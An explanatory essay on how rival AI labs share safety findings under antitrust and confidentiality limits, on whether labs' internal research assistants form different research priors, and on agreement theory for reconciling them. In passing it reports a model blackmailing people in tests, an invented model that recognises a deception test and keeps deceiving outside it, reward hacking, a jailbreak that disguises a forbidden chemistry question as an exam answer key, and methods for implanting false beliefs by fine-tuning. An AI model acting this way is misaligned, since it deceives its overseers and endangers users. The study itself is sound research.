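# Sharing safety findings between rival AI developers under antitrust and confidentiality constraints

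## What a lab knows about safety and does not publish

Companies that train advanced AI models share safety findings with one another, but they also compete for customers, staff and investors, and two bodies of law limit what they may say. Antitrust law restricts exchanges that could reduce competition. The law of trade secrets and confidentiality protects information that is valuable because it is secret, or that someone disclosed in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, runs a channel for sharing some of what the law allows. The subject has grown more complicated since the companies began to give much of their research work to their own AI models, which can draw on private records.

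A frontier lab ("lab" for short) is a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. A safety finding is any result, observation or judgement about whether a model is safe or how to make it safe. Internal knowledge is a wider category that includes everything the public cannot access in a lab's code, documents, experiment records and staff's heads.

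A lab's alignment researchers look for training methods that make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Red-teamers attack the lab's own models, partly to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its training should prevent. Evaluators test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Engineers build systems that monitor AI agents. Labs publish some of this work as papers but keep much of the rest internal. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post by a participant in the MATS research programme, credits Anthropic with publishing its work on Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles) and Google DeepMind with publishing a hundred-page account of its approach to the safety of highly general AI.

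### Why it stays inside

The most innocent reason for not publishing is the work involved. A paper takes weeks that a team could spend on the next model, and labs set a high bar for what goes out under their name. According to the post, a lead Anthropic researcher said that staff are "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. This affects engineering-heavy safety work most. A dozen small improvements to a published method may matter a good deal in practice, but nobody writes them up because none of them looks like a contribution to the field.

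Failed methods are even less likely to be published, since they offer little novelty and poor publicity. A former OpenAI policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get over the previous few years, and was hardest to get for papers that raise a problem without solving it. One reader of the post recalled that after Anthropic reported its Claude model blackmailing people in tests, many articles vilified the model, and Anthropic took the blame for the behaviour it had disclosed.

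Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak, for example, shows people how to misuse a model until the lab fixes the vulnerability. Other findings would help rivals build stronger models whether or not those rivals cared about safety. One example is scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot check themselves, which also makes models more useful. Models also learn from public text, and the researcher Alex Turner has argued that text describing how AIs misbehave may make later models more likely to misbehave in the same way.

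A lab may also withhold a finding because it gives the lab a commercial edge, which the post calls "safety hoarding." Corporate customers pay for reliability, so a technique that stops models from reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) improves the product. A lab that can already meet a stricter law would also gain if legislators passed one. The post attributes these incentives to legal, communications, strategy and leadership teams rather than researchers, and suggests that the more mundane explanations probably account for most unpublished work. A commenter argues that a customer cares whether a model deletes its files, but the risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone, so no customer has much reason to pay one vendor to reduce it. If that is right, the commercial motive applies mainly to everyday reliability and only weakly to research on catastrophic risk,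 except where one technique serves both.

The post recounts 2025 interviews with people in the self-driving car business, in which Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies withheld crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Interviewees also feared that the way a company collects and labels its data would show rivals how its models work. AI labs face the same difficulty, because they often cannot explain a safety result without describing the system that produced it.

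### How much goes unpublished

Nobody has a good count of the safety findings that labs don't publish. The post lists a study of labs' publication rates as work for others. For now, the evidence consists of personal accounts and what outside reviewers saw but could not publish.

Accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes conflict less than they first appear to. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote of that work in July 2025 that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of the company's research on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) is published, but acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. French-Owen was describing a large staff working mainly on practical problems such as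 hate speech, bioweapons and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads. He and Gao could both be right if OpenAI publishes its theoretical research but not the practical work that makes up most of the total. Google DeepMind has more formal restrictions. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to convince several staff members before publication.

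One blogger gathered these few comments, mostly from 2025. Firmer evidence has since come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has worked inside labs under agreements that let the host redact private information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. It described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* suggests what such material includes. Anthropic had shown the reviewers an internal review of its own risk report, results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, details of a staff survey and five passages that it had cut from the public version.

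Redaction does not always matter so much. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the reviewers stated that no redacted information was important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the reviews asked different questions. An outsider can discuss in fairly general terms whether agents might escape control, but evidence about how fast a lab's research is moving consists largely of the research itself.

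Labs can also change their minds about what to keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and a curve of it over time shows how quickly a lab is progressing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that labs rarely share such data. He then published Anthropic's curve because OpenAI's chief scientist had published OpenAI's the month before. So labs withhold some information because no other lab has published first. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes limited public knowledge of how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most advanced models, particularly those they use only in-house.

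### Research assistants and what they can read

A research assistant here is an AI model that a lab uses to do or help with its own research. It may be the model the lab sells or a stronger one it has not released. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release.

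Labs already rely heavily on these assistants. OpenAI published its latest measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation could explain part of the rise. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from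 under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised.

People still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in an earlier instalment from September, put high-level planning at a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI's researchers complained in November about the agents' research judgement. But the same researchers told OpenAI that its coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights behind the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest model. An assistant that contributes ideas has some influence on what the lab tries next, so the source of those ideas begins to matter.

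Private knowledge can get into an assistant's work by three routes. First, the lab can train the model on internal code, documents and experiment records. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so what it learns affects every answer. Second, the lab can leave the weights unchanged and let the model search internal files while it works. This is called retrieval, and it gives the assistant only what it finds, and only for that task. Third, staff can tell the assistant what to do, which tools to use and which approaches they have already abandoned, which passes on some of the lab's experience. C3 AI, a business software company rather than a frontier lab, has described trying all three on its private code. It first gave leading models detailed prompts, search over its documentation and access to its tools, and tested them on 97 internal coding tasks. It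 judged the results not good enough, so it fine-tuned existing models, training them further on its own material. The company's account is also an advertisement, but it shows that a firm may see a reason to go beyond retrieval.

The public record on frontier labs covers retrieval and instruction far better than training. OpenAI reported in September that its agents troubleshoot internal research infrastructure so well that one team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues. An agent must read private code and error logs to repair private systems. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had also needed at least one human intervention, so staff were adding their own judgement. Anthropic has described Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken pipeline before asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Google and Meta took part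 in METR's study of agents inside labs, which shows that they use such agents but not what the agents may read.

Outsiders can only infer whether any of these labs trains its assistants on private research records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs disclose whether their internal models are fine-tuned variants of the public ones, so outsiders evidently cannot count on being told. Labs have the records and an obvious use for them, but also a reason to hold back, because a model trained on secrets might repeat them to customers if the lab later sold it. Labs are unlikely to settle the question soon, since, as the paper notes, details of how a lab uses its internal models could expose its proprietary workflows to competitors.

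Private knowledge may affect an assistant's research prior as well as the facts it can look up. A research prior is how likely the assistant thinks it is, before the next experiment, that a given hypothesis is true or a given method will work. Suppose two labs each ask their assistant whether a certain training method will reduce deception in a large model. One assistant puts the chance at 60% and recommends a month of experiments. The other puts it at 10%, perhaps because its lab has tried something similar, and recommends spending the month on something else.

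### Five sample items

Labs' internal knowledge is too varied for a single answer about what rivals may share. The five examples below use invented labs, events and numbers.

1. **A jailbreak.** A red-teamer at Lab A finds that a forbidden chemistry question, disguised as the answer key to a school exam, gets a full reply from Lab A's model. With small changes the trick also works on the models of two rivals. The finding fits on a page, and it is useful to the rivals the same afternoon.

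2. **A dangerous-capability test result.** Lab B runs an unreleased model against a sealed copy of a company network. The model breaks in on seven attempts out of ten, where its predecessor never succeeded. The result is a warning to everyone who is training a model of similar size. It also tells competitors that Lab B has a much stronger model on the way.

3. **A failed alignment experiment.** Lab C penalises deceptive answers during training. In small models deception falls from 20% of test answers to 2%. In the lab's largest model the test score improves just as much, but further checks show that the model has learned to recognise the test and deceives as often as before outside it. The team drops the method after three months and writes nothing beyond a few notes in an experiment log. Lab A is about to start on the same idea.

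4. **A training recipe with its tools.** Lab B's safety researchers work inside a particular set-up: a mixture of training data, an order of training stages, settings for the reward signal, and the software that launches and records experiments. Many of their results hold only within that set-up, and a rival who wanted to reproduce them would need a good part of it. It is also how Lab B makes its product.

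5. **A research lead's ranking of agendas.** The head of alignment at Lab C keeps a two-page memo that orders eight lines of research by promise. Methods that read a model's internal states come first. A scheme in which two models debate before a human judge comes sixth, with the comment "never survives scale". A few of the placings rest on experiments anyone at the lab could look up, and the others on conversations, hunches and years of watching projects fail. The memo is close to being a research prior in written form, and an assistant that reads it before planning a project starts from the lead's expectations.

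## Whether assistants from different labs hold different research priors

Nobody has shown that the assistants of two real labs disagree as sharply as the invented pair above, which gave one training method a 60% and a 10% chance of working. Models from different labs learn from much the same public text and make the same mistakes in many tests, which is a good reason to expect their assistants to hold similar priors. But there is also good reason to expect differences, because a lab can train its assistant on experiment logs that no other lab has, and training on documents can change what a model treats as true. Divergence is still a hypothesis, and how to test it depends on which beliefs might differ.

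### Facts, habits and judgements

The simplest difference could be in the assistants' factual beliefs. An assistant that has read Lab C's notes on the lab's failed experiment will doubt that penalising deceptive answers works in a large model, while Lab A's assistant, which has not read them, may not share that doubt.

Habits of method are the tools, metrics and baselines (the standard methods a new one has to beat) that an assistant uses by default. Lab B's assistant would probably plan its experiments around Lab B's training recipe because the code it works with supports that recipe, even if it has no view on whether the recipe is best.

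Two assistants could agree on every known result about debate between models and still disagree on whether debate deserves another year of work. Lab C's ranking of research agendas consists largely of such judgements about what is worth trying.

Disagreements between people have similar causes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and then discuss their disagreements in pairs. Based on the transcripts, 23% of the disagreements came from different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Most of the rest had more mundane causes, such as one person misreading the proposal.

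Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. The ten researchers came from two organisations outside the labs, so private records probably explain little of this disagreement. Any claim that assistants from different labs have different priors has to allow for that much disagreement among people who read the same literature.

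### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the context

An assistant's private knowledge may be in its weights or in its context, which is the text available to it during a task, including any files it has retrieved. Context is easy to replace. If two assistants disagree only because they are reading different files, someone with both sets could reverse the disagreement by swapping them. If the disagreement comes from the weights, the effect of a rival's document also depends on what the model learned in training.

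Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments with false facts. Researchers use false facts because a model might already have learned a true one, which would hide the effect of the training. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic. It starts with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then writes many documents that treat this description as fact, and the researchers train the target model on them as if they were ordinary text. The method worked for all but the most implausible claims.

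In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deep such beliefs go. They put 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried to persuade the original model with the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written.

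One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted model and the trained model readily used the false facts in indirect tasks like these. But when a second model argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the trained model usually maintained it and argued back. Telling the trained model that its training had included something false, and that it should reason from first principles, made only a small difference.

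How well training instilled a claim depended a good deal on its plausibility. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, stayed fragile even after training. By contrast, nothing in the model's original training data contradicted claims about later events. In a stricter test on a smaller model, a classifier reading that model's internal activity could not distinguish any of these later-event claims from genuine knowledge. An unpublished experiment resembles these later events. Lab C's failed experiment would contradict at most a few optimistic papers, so training could probably instil knowledge of it without much difficulty.

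There are two reasons for caution. First, Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and left connected systems of belief and normative beliefs to future work. A research lead's ranking of agendas is both connected and normative. Second, their training documents approached each claim from many angles, and they found that this variety was a key reason the beliefs spread to new situations. A real experiment log might record a fact only once, and briefly. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Stanford, reports that models can fail to reverse facts they learned by fine-tuning or draw simple deductions from them, but can make wider inferences when the same facts are in the context. A lab might therefore get less from raw logs by training its assistant on them than by letting the assistant read them.

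The difference between putting information in a model's weights and putting it in its context has also become smaller. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a tag stating its fact, and the model learned to treat whatever appeared in the tag as true. When the tag contained facts the model had never seen, it acted on them without mentioning the prompt at a rate of 0.09 before this training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When challenged, it still held these beliefs less firmly than a model trained on the fact itself.

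The figure of 0.09 makes ordinary prompting look worse than it is. When the original model accepted a fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from, and the scoring counted that as a failure. But a lab would want its research assistant to cite the experiment log. The relevant test of a research prior is whether the assistant acts on the log, and ordinary context does fairly well on that test until someone argues with the assistant.

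### Whether training text can shift judgement

The nearest evidence on whether assistants from different labs hold different research priors comes from studies of how training text affects a model's general tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the amount of text about AI in their training data. Extra documents about AI misbehaving made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

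The effects may not spread far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift faded as questions moved away from the subjects of those conversations, though it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. By analogy, an assistant trained on years of Lab C's complaints about debate might propose debate less often, and perhaps also similar schemes, but its view of an unrelated agenda would change little. It is also uncertain whether a text as short as a two-page memo would have an effect. When Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacking to see whether its behaviour would change, it named the large volume of text as a key limitation of the work.

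Baig and colleagues put examples of researchers' past preferences in models' contexts, then asked the models to predict new ones. The examples helped some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Anthropic's Opus 5. The team concluded from the models' written justifications that they often used crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. An assistant that reads Lab C's ranking may copy the order of the eight agendas without being any better at placing a ninth.

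### How alike the public models are

One argument against divergence is that models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard and 42% among 349 models on another. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13% respectively. Being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them, so the best models may be the most alike.

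Flawed questions or common human misconceptions could explain some of this agreement. In a smaller test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared confident wrong answers on hard science questions. But the test used only 46 questions, and the match between the wrong answers was not statistically significant in every comparison.

Open-ended questions are closer to research because they have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 such questions. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the embeddings were. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river.

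Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how similar any two answers to the same question would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of such pairs passed the 80% threshold for convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The river also still appeared in about 80% of answers from 15 newer models. But changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models have more ideas available than they produce at first.

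Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Two later studies did, and their results point in different directions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that model families resembled one another more than people did in almost every language tested. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled product ideas from older models by OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, and found the mixture almost as varied as a set of human ideas. Pooling would have added little if all four models drew on the same few ideas, so it seems that each model repeats itself but they do not all repeat the same ideas.

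Models from different labs show a strong common pattern in the research ideas they produce. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and worked out which earlier studies had probably inspired each one. They gave summaries of those studies to nine models and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were based on connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Given the same inputs, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which come from different labs, produced ideas with an average similarity of 0.83 to each other, but 0.72 and 0.78 respectively to the human idea. When these two models worked from summaries of the full papers, their ideas moved further from the human pattern.

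This looks like a shared habit of method, and *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar. Six models read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers at 18% of the level at which the human papers matched one another. They overlapped with human work far more often on the problem and the motivation than on the approach or the research plan. In one example, a human team retrained part of a network to reduce the overhead of moving data, while an AI proposal left the network alone and added software around it. But the same model, given different instructions, also produced a proposal that matched the human approach, so instructions can sometimes shift the habit.

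Zhong and colleagues compared each model with people, so their result does not show how much the models agree with one another. The TASTE scores don't show this either. Baig and colleagues tested models from eight developers on 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. The models scored from 41% to 60%, while human researchers scored an estimated 77%. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. Models that all score near 50% might be making the same choices or completely different ones.

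Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries that force a model to trade one value against another, and put them to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Each model had its own pattern of priorities. The queries tested general values that might matter in answering any user, but deciding what research is worth doing also involves trade-offs. So the labs' separate training choices already produce some differences of judgement, whether or not their assistants learn from internal records.

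These studies make it unlikely that public models from different labs start with very different views of science. The models tend to make similar errors and favor combining existing work, though their values differ more. This evidence describes the models before a lab adds its private records.

### Why private records would push the other way

Public data tends to make assistants from different labs alike because every lab can collect the same papers, code and web pages. Models may also learn from text that other models wrote, which Jiang and colleagues suggest as one possible cause of the similarity they found. A lab's private records, however, reach only its own assistant.

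Some arithmetic shows how much private evidence a disagreement needs. Suppose public evidence alone would lead both labs' assistants to the same odds that a method works. Private evidence multiplies those odds by a number called a Bayes factor, which is how much likelier the evidence would be if the method worked than if it did not. If the private evidence is independent of the public evidence once we fix whether the method works, then

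odds at Lab A ÷ odds at Lab B = Bayes factor at Lab A ÷ Bayes factor at Lab B.

The public evidence cancels out of the ratio between the two assistants' odds. A probability of 60% is odds of 1.5, and 10% is odds of one ninth, so the assistants' odds in the earlier example differ by a factor of 13.5. A careful three-month experiment could supply evidence that strong, but a passing remark in a meeting should not. Real models do not update this neatly, but the calculation shows why more shared reading would not be enough to remove the disagreement. A new public paper would multiply both assistants' odds by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged.

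Private records do not always make the labs' assistants diverge. If Lab A had also run Lab C's failed experiment, both assistants would doubt the method, contrary to the published literature. Divergence should be greatest on questions that one lab has studied closely, another has not, and the public literature barely covers.

### An experiment that would measure it

All the comparisons above used models that the public can query or download. None involved asking the same research questions of assistants that two labs had trained on their own internal material, and no such comparison appears to be public. Researchers could run one in two stages, starting outside the labs.

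For the first stage, researchers would take one open-weight model and write archives for two fictional labs, A and B. Each archive would contain experiment logs, code and a ranking of agendas. The archives would conflict on some hypotheses and agree on others, and many hypotheses would have results in only one archive. The researchers would train two copies of the model on each archive, and two more on neutral documents of the same length. Untrained copies would get the archives in their context instead. Half the records should be as terse as real logs, to test whether training works without polished teaching documents.

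The neutral copies guard against a known side effect of training on a narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training strongly biases a model's internal activity towards that subject. Slocum and colleagues added ordinary web pages to their training data because the model otherwise brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. An assistant that mentions debate in every plan may have picked up a habit from its training rather than a considered view of debate.

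Each kind of divergence needs its own task:

| What might differ | What the assistant does | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about facts | Gives a probability for each of several hundred hypotheses | Average gap in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) |
| Habits of method | Plans an experiment with a free choice of tools, baselines and metrics | Share of choices that differ |
| Judgements of worth | Chooses between two proposals on a fixed budget | Share of pairs on which the choices differ |

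In the judgement task, both assistants should receive the same list of facts and probabilities before they choose. Otherwise a disagreement about whether a method works would look like a disagreement about whether it is worth trying. Each pair of proposals should also appear in both orders, since Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

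Two copies trained on the same archive will not give identical answers either, so the researchers have to subtract that noise. If d(A, B) is the measured difference between an assistant trained on archive A and one trained on archive B, and A′ and B′ are the second copies, the quantity of interest is

D = d(A, B) − ½[d(A, A′) + d(B, B′)].

A value of D near zero would mean that the archives made no difference beyond random variation in training. The test needs more pairs of proposals than TASTE has. With 92 independent pairs, the margin of error on an agreement rate is about ten percentage points, and reducing it to three would take roughly 1,070 pairs. Using that many is feasible because measuring whether two assistants agree doesn't require human ratings, which are needed only to judge which assistant is right.

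The researchers would then give the assistant trained on archive A the files from archive B. On questions where archive A has no evidence, a good reasoner should fully adopt the view that archive B supports. Where the archives conflict, its view should end up in between. If the assistant barely changes its view in either case, the divergence is in its weights and sharing documents will not easily remove it. Repeating the questions after challenging the assistant, as Slocum and colleagues did, would show whether any change lasts.

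The second stage would take place inside real labs. Each lab would put the same questions to its public model, then to its internal assistant without access to company files, and finally to the same assistant with access. Labs' public models already differ for many reasons, so the study would measure how much the difference between labs grows at each step. An internal assistant may also be a stronger model than the public one, which could account for some of that growth. Researchers at each lab should answer the questions too, to show whether the assistants differ more or less than the people they work with. An outside evaluator would have to hold the answers and publish only the overall differences, because a rival that saw a lab's assistant give a promising method a 10% chance could infer that the lab had probably tried it.

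A last test would show whether the differences affect the research itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as automated alignment researchers had reduced ten kinds of alignment failure. It scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect performance it closed. In a test on deception, the best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. An evaluator could give two labs' assistants the same failure to work on and the same computing budget, then record which methods each tried first and how much of the gap each closed. If they began with different methods and finished with the same one, their different priors would have wasted some time and computing. If one never tried the method that worked for the other, it would have missed a solution.

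## What it takes to reconcile two priors

If assistants at two labs hold different research priors, the labs could try to bring those priors closer by exchanging opinions, experimental results or whole archives. Economists and statisticians have worked out what ideal reasoners would need to exchange to reach agreement. Real assistants fall short of that ideal, but the theory helps show which exchanges could work.

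"Prior" has a stricter meaning in this theory. An assistant's research prior already reflects any private records it has learned from, while a theorist's prior is what a reasoner would believe without any private information. The reasoner's belief after taking that information into account is its posterior. Two assistants can therefore have different research priors and still have a common prior in the theorist's sense. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, describe people with common priors as those who "would believe the same thing given the same information". A lab could check whether two assistants have a common prior by giving both the same files and comparing their answers.

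### Why a common prior leads to agreement

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Lab A's assistant gives a method probability p of working and Lab B's assistant gives it probability q. Let E stand for everything that is common knowledge between them. Given only E, Lab A's assistant might hold any of several bodies of evidence, but every one of them must lead it to p, or p would not be common knowledge. Averaging over them gives

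P(method works | E) = p.

The same argument about Lab B's assistant gives P(method works | E) = q. Since p and q are the same conditional probability under the same prior, p = q. Neither assistant has to see the other's evidence, because each can treat the other's opinion as a summary of it.

People who disagree don't usually start with common knowledge of each other's opinions, but *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that they can reach it by talking. One agent announces its probability, the other updates and announces its own, and they continue in turn. If each agent has only finitely many possible bodies of evidence, they eventually agree. For any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 rounds and agree in round n. The repetitions are informative because each one rules out evidence that would have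 made the speaker change its mind.

Forty years later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that any finite exchange of opinions could come from two perfectly rational agents, unless one claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. So if one assistant keeps repeating 60% and another keeps repeating 10%, an observer can't tell from the transcript whether their priors differ or they just need more time.

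Agents can also agree and still miss what their combined evidence would show. In an example from a review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that their numbers match. Whatever they rolled, each says one in six and knows the other will too. They agree, but if Alice told Bob her number, he would know whether they matched.

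Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense, because the evidence behind an exact probability can nearly always be inferred from it. In the review's second example, the dice are slightly unfair, and a player who rolls a six raises his estimate from 16.669% to 17.0%, so the other player can infer what he rolled. This result is of little help in practice, because an assistant that says "about 60%" reveals much less about its evidence.

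*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) proves that agreement need not take too long, the opposite of what Aaronson first conjectured. Two agents with a common prior can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each. If a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable and the procedure may fail one time in ten, that is about 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. This bound does not depend on how much evidence each agent holds, so in principle two labs could agree on a question by exchanging far less than their archives contain.

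Working out what to say is much harder. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion at the same settings, and he described it as impractical. He also measured only how fast the agents agree. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) addresses the separate question of when their agreed estimate is close to the truth.

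### Where assistants depart from the theory

The common prior is the most doubtful assumption. Public models make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that their priors are similar, but Aumann's proof requires them to be identical. Defenders of the assumption argue that whatever made two people's priors differ, the two had the same prior before it happened, and everything since then counts as information. Aaronson takes this argument seriously but ends by calling the assumption "fundamentally misguided". He points out that Sunday school teachers are to some extent giving five-year-olds their priors, rather than information for updating a shared prior over possible religions.

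His objection applies even more clearly to AI models. A model's weights start as random numbers that encode nothing about alignment research, and any prior it has on the subject comes from training. Labs use different data, architectures and reward signals, so there is no earlier stage at which their models shared a prior.

Aaronson also considers a case where Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Bob thinks there is a 5% chance. He shows that if they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to rise, on average, to 90% once he hears hers. Researchers could use this as a test. If one assistant gives a method a 60% chance and a rival assistant gives it 10%, they could tell the first assistant its rival's estimate and ask what the rival would say after hearing "60%". An answer of 20% would show that the assistant does not treat its rival as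 a reasoner with the same prior.

Assistants also don't update as exactly as the theorems require. Baig and colleagues found that a model's stated preference can depend on which of two proposals it reads first, and such a model has no single opinion to report. Averaging over many runs would remove some of that noise, but it would help less with a belief from training that no argument changes.

Lab A's assistant would also need to know what Lab B's assistant might have seen. Aaronson notes that agents who lack this knowledge cannot infer anything from each other's opinions, so exchanging them is useless. Labs keep lists of their experiments private, so Lab A's assistant would have to guess. It would also have to trust Lab B's assistant to report honestly, even though a competitor wrote that assistant's instructions. Common knowledge is the easiest condition to approximate, because both assistants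 could post their opinions to a log that each knows the other reads.

### A worked example with counts

Labs can avoid much of this difficulty by exchanging results instead of opinions. Suppose both assistants want to estimate how often a training method works, and each describes its uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard way to do so for a rate. An assistant with the prior Beta(a, b) expects a success rate of a/(a + b). After seeing s successes and f failures, it updates to Beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b act like successes and failures it has already counted.

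Both assistants start with a Beta(2, 2) prior, which has an expected rate of 0.5. Lab A sees one success and seven failures, while Lab B sees six successes and two failures. The table shows each assistant's updated estimate, depending on what the labs exchange.

| Exchange | Lab A's assistant | Lab B's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beta(3, 9), mean 0.25 | Beta(8, 4), mean 0.67 |
| All counts | Beta(9, 11), mean 0.45 | Beta(9, 11), mean 0.45 |
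| Failures only, taken at face value | Beta(3, 11), mean 0.21 | Beta(8, 11), mean 0.42 |
| All counts, but Lab B started at Beta(20, 5) | Beta(9, 11), mean 0.45 | Beta(27, 14), mean 0.66 |

The labs can remove their disagreement by exchanging all their counts, which takes four numbers. Sometimes sharing an estimate would work as well. If Lab B's assistant knows that Lab A started at Beta(2, 2) and ran eight trials, it can work out from Lab A's estimate of 0.25 that exactly one trial succeeded. Without the number of trials it cannot, because no successes in four trials or four in twenty would also give 0.25. Combined with Lab B's own results, these two possibilities would lead to estimates of 0.50 and 0.38 respectively.

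Sharing only failures halves the gap between the assistants, from 0.42 to 0.21, but it moves Lab A's assistant away from the pooled answer of 0.45 and Lab B's slightly past it. Labs might well share this way, since a failure is a useful warning to others and a success may be worth keeping for a product. If they did so across many methods, their assistants would become too pessimistic about all of them. The problem is easy to fix in this example, because if each lab also states how many trials it ran, the other can subtract the failures to get the number of successes.

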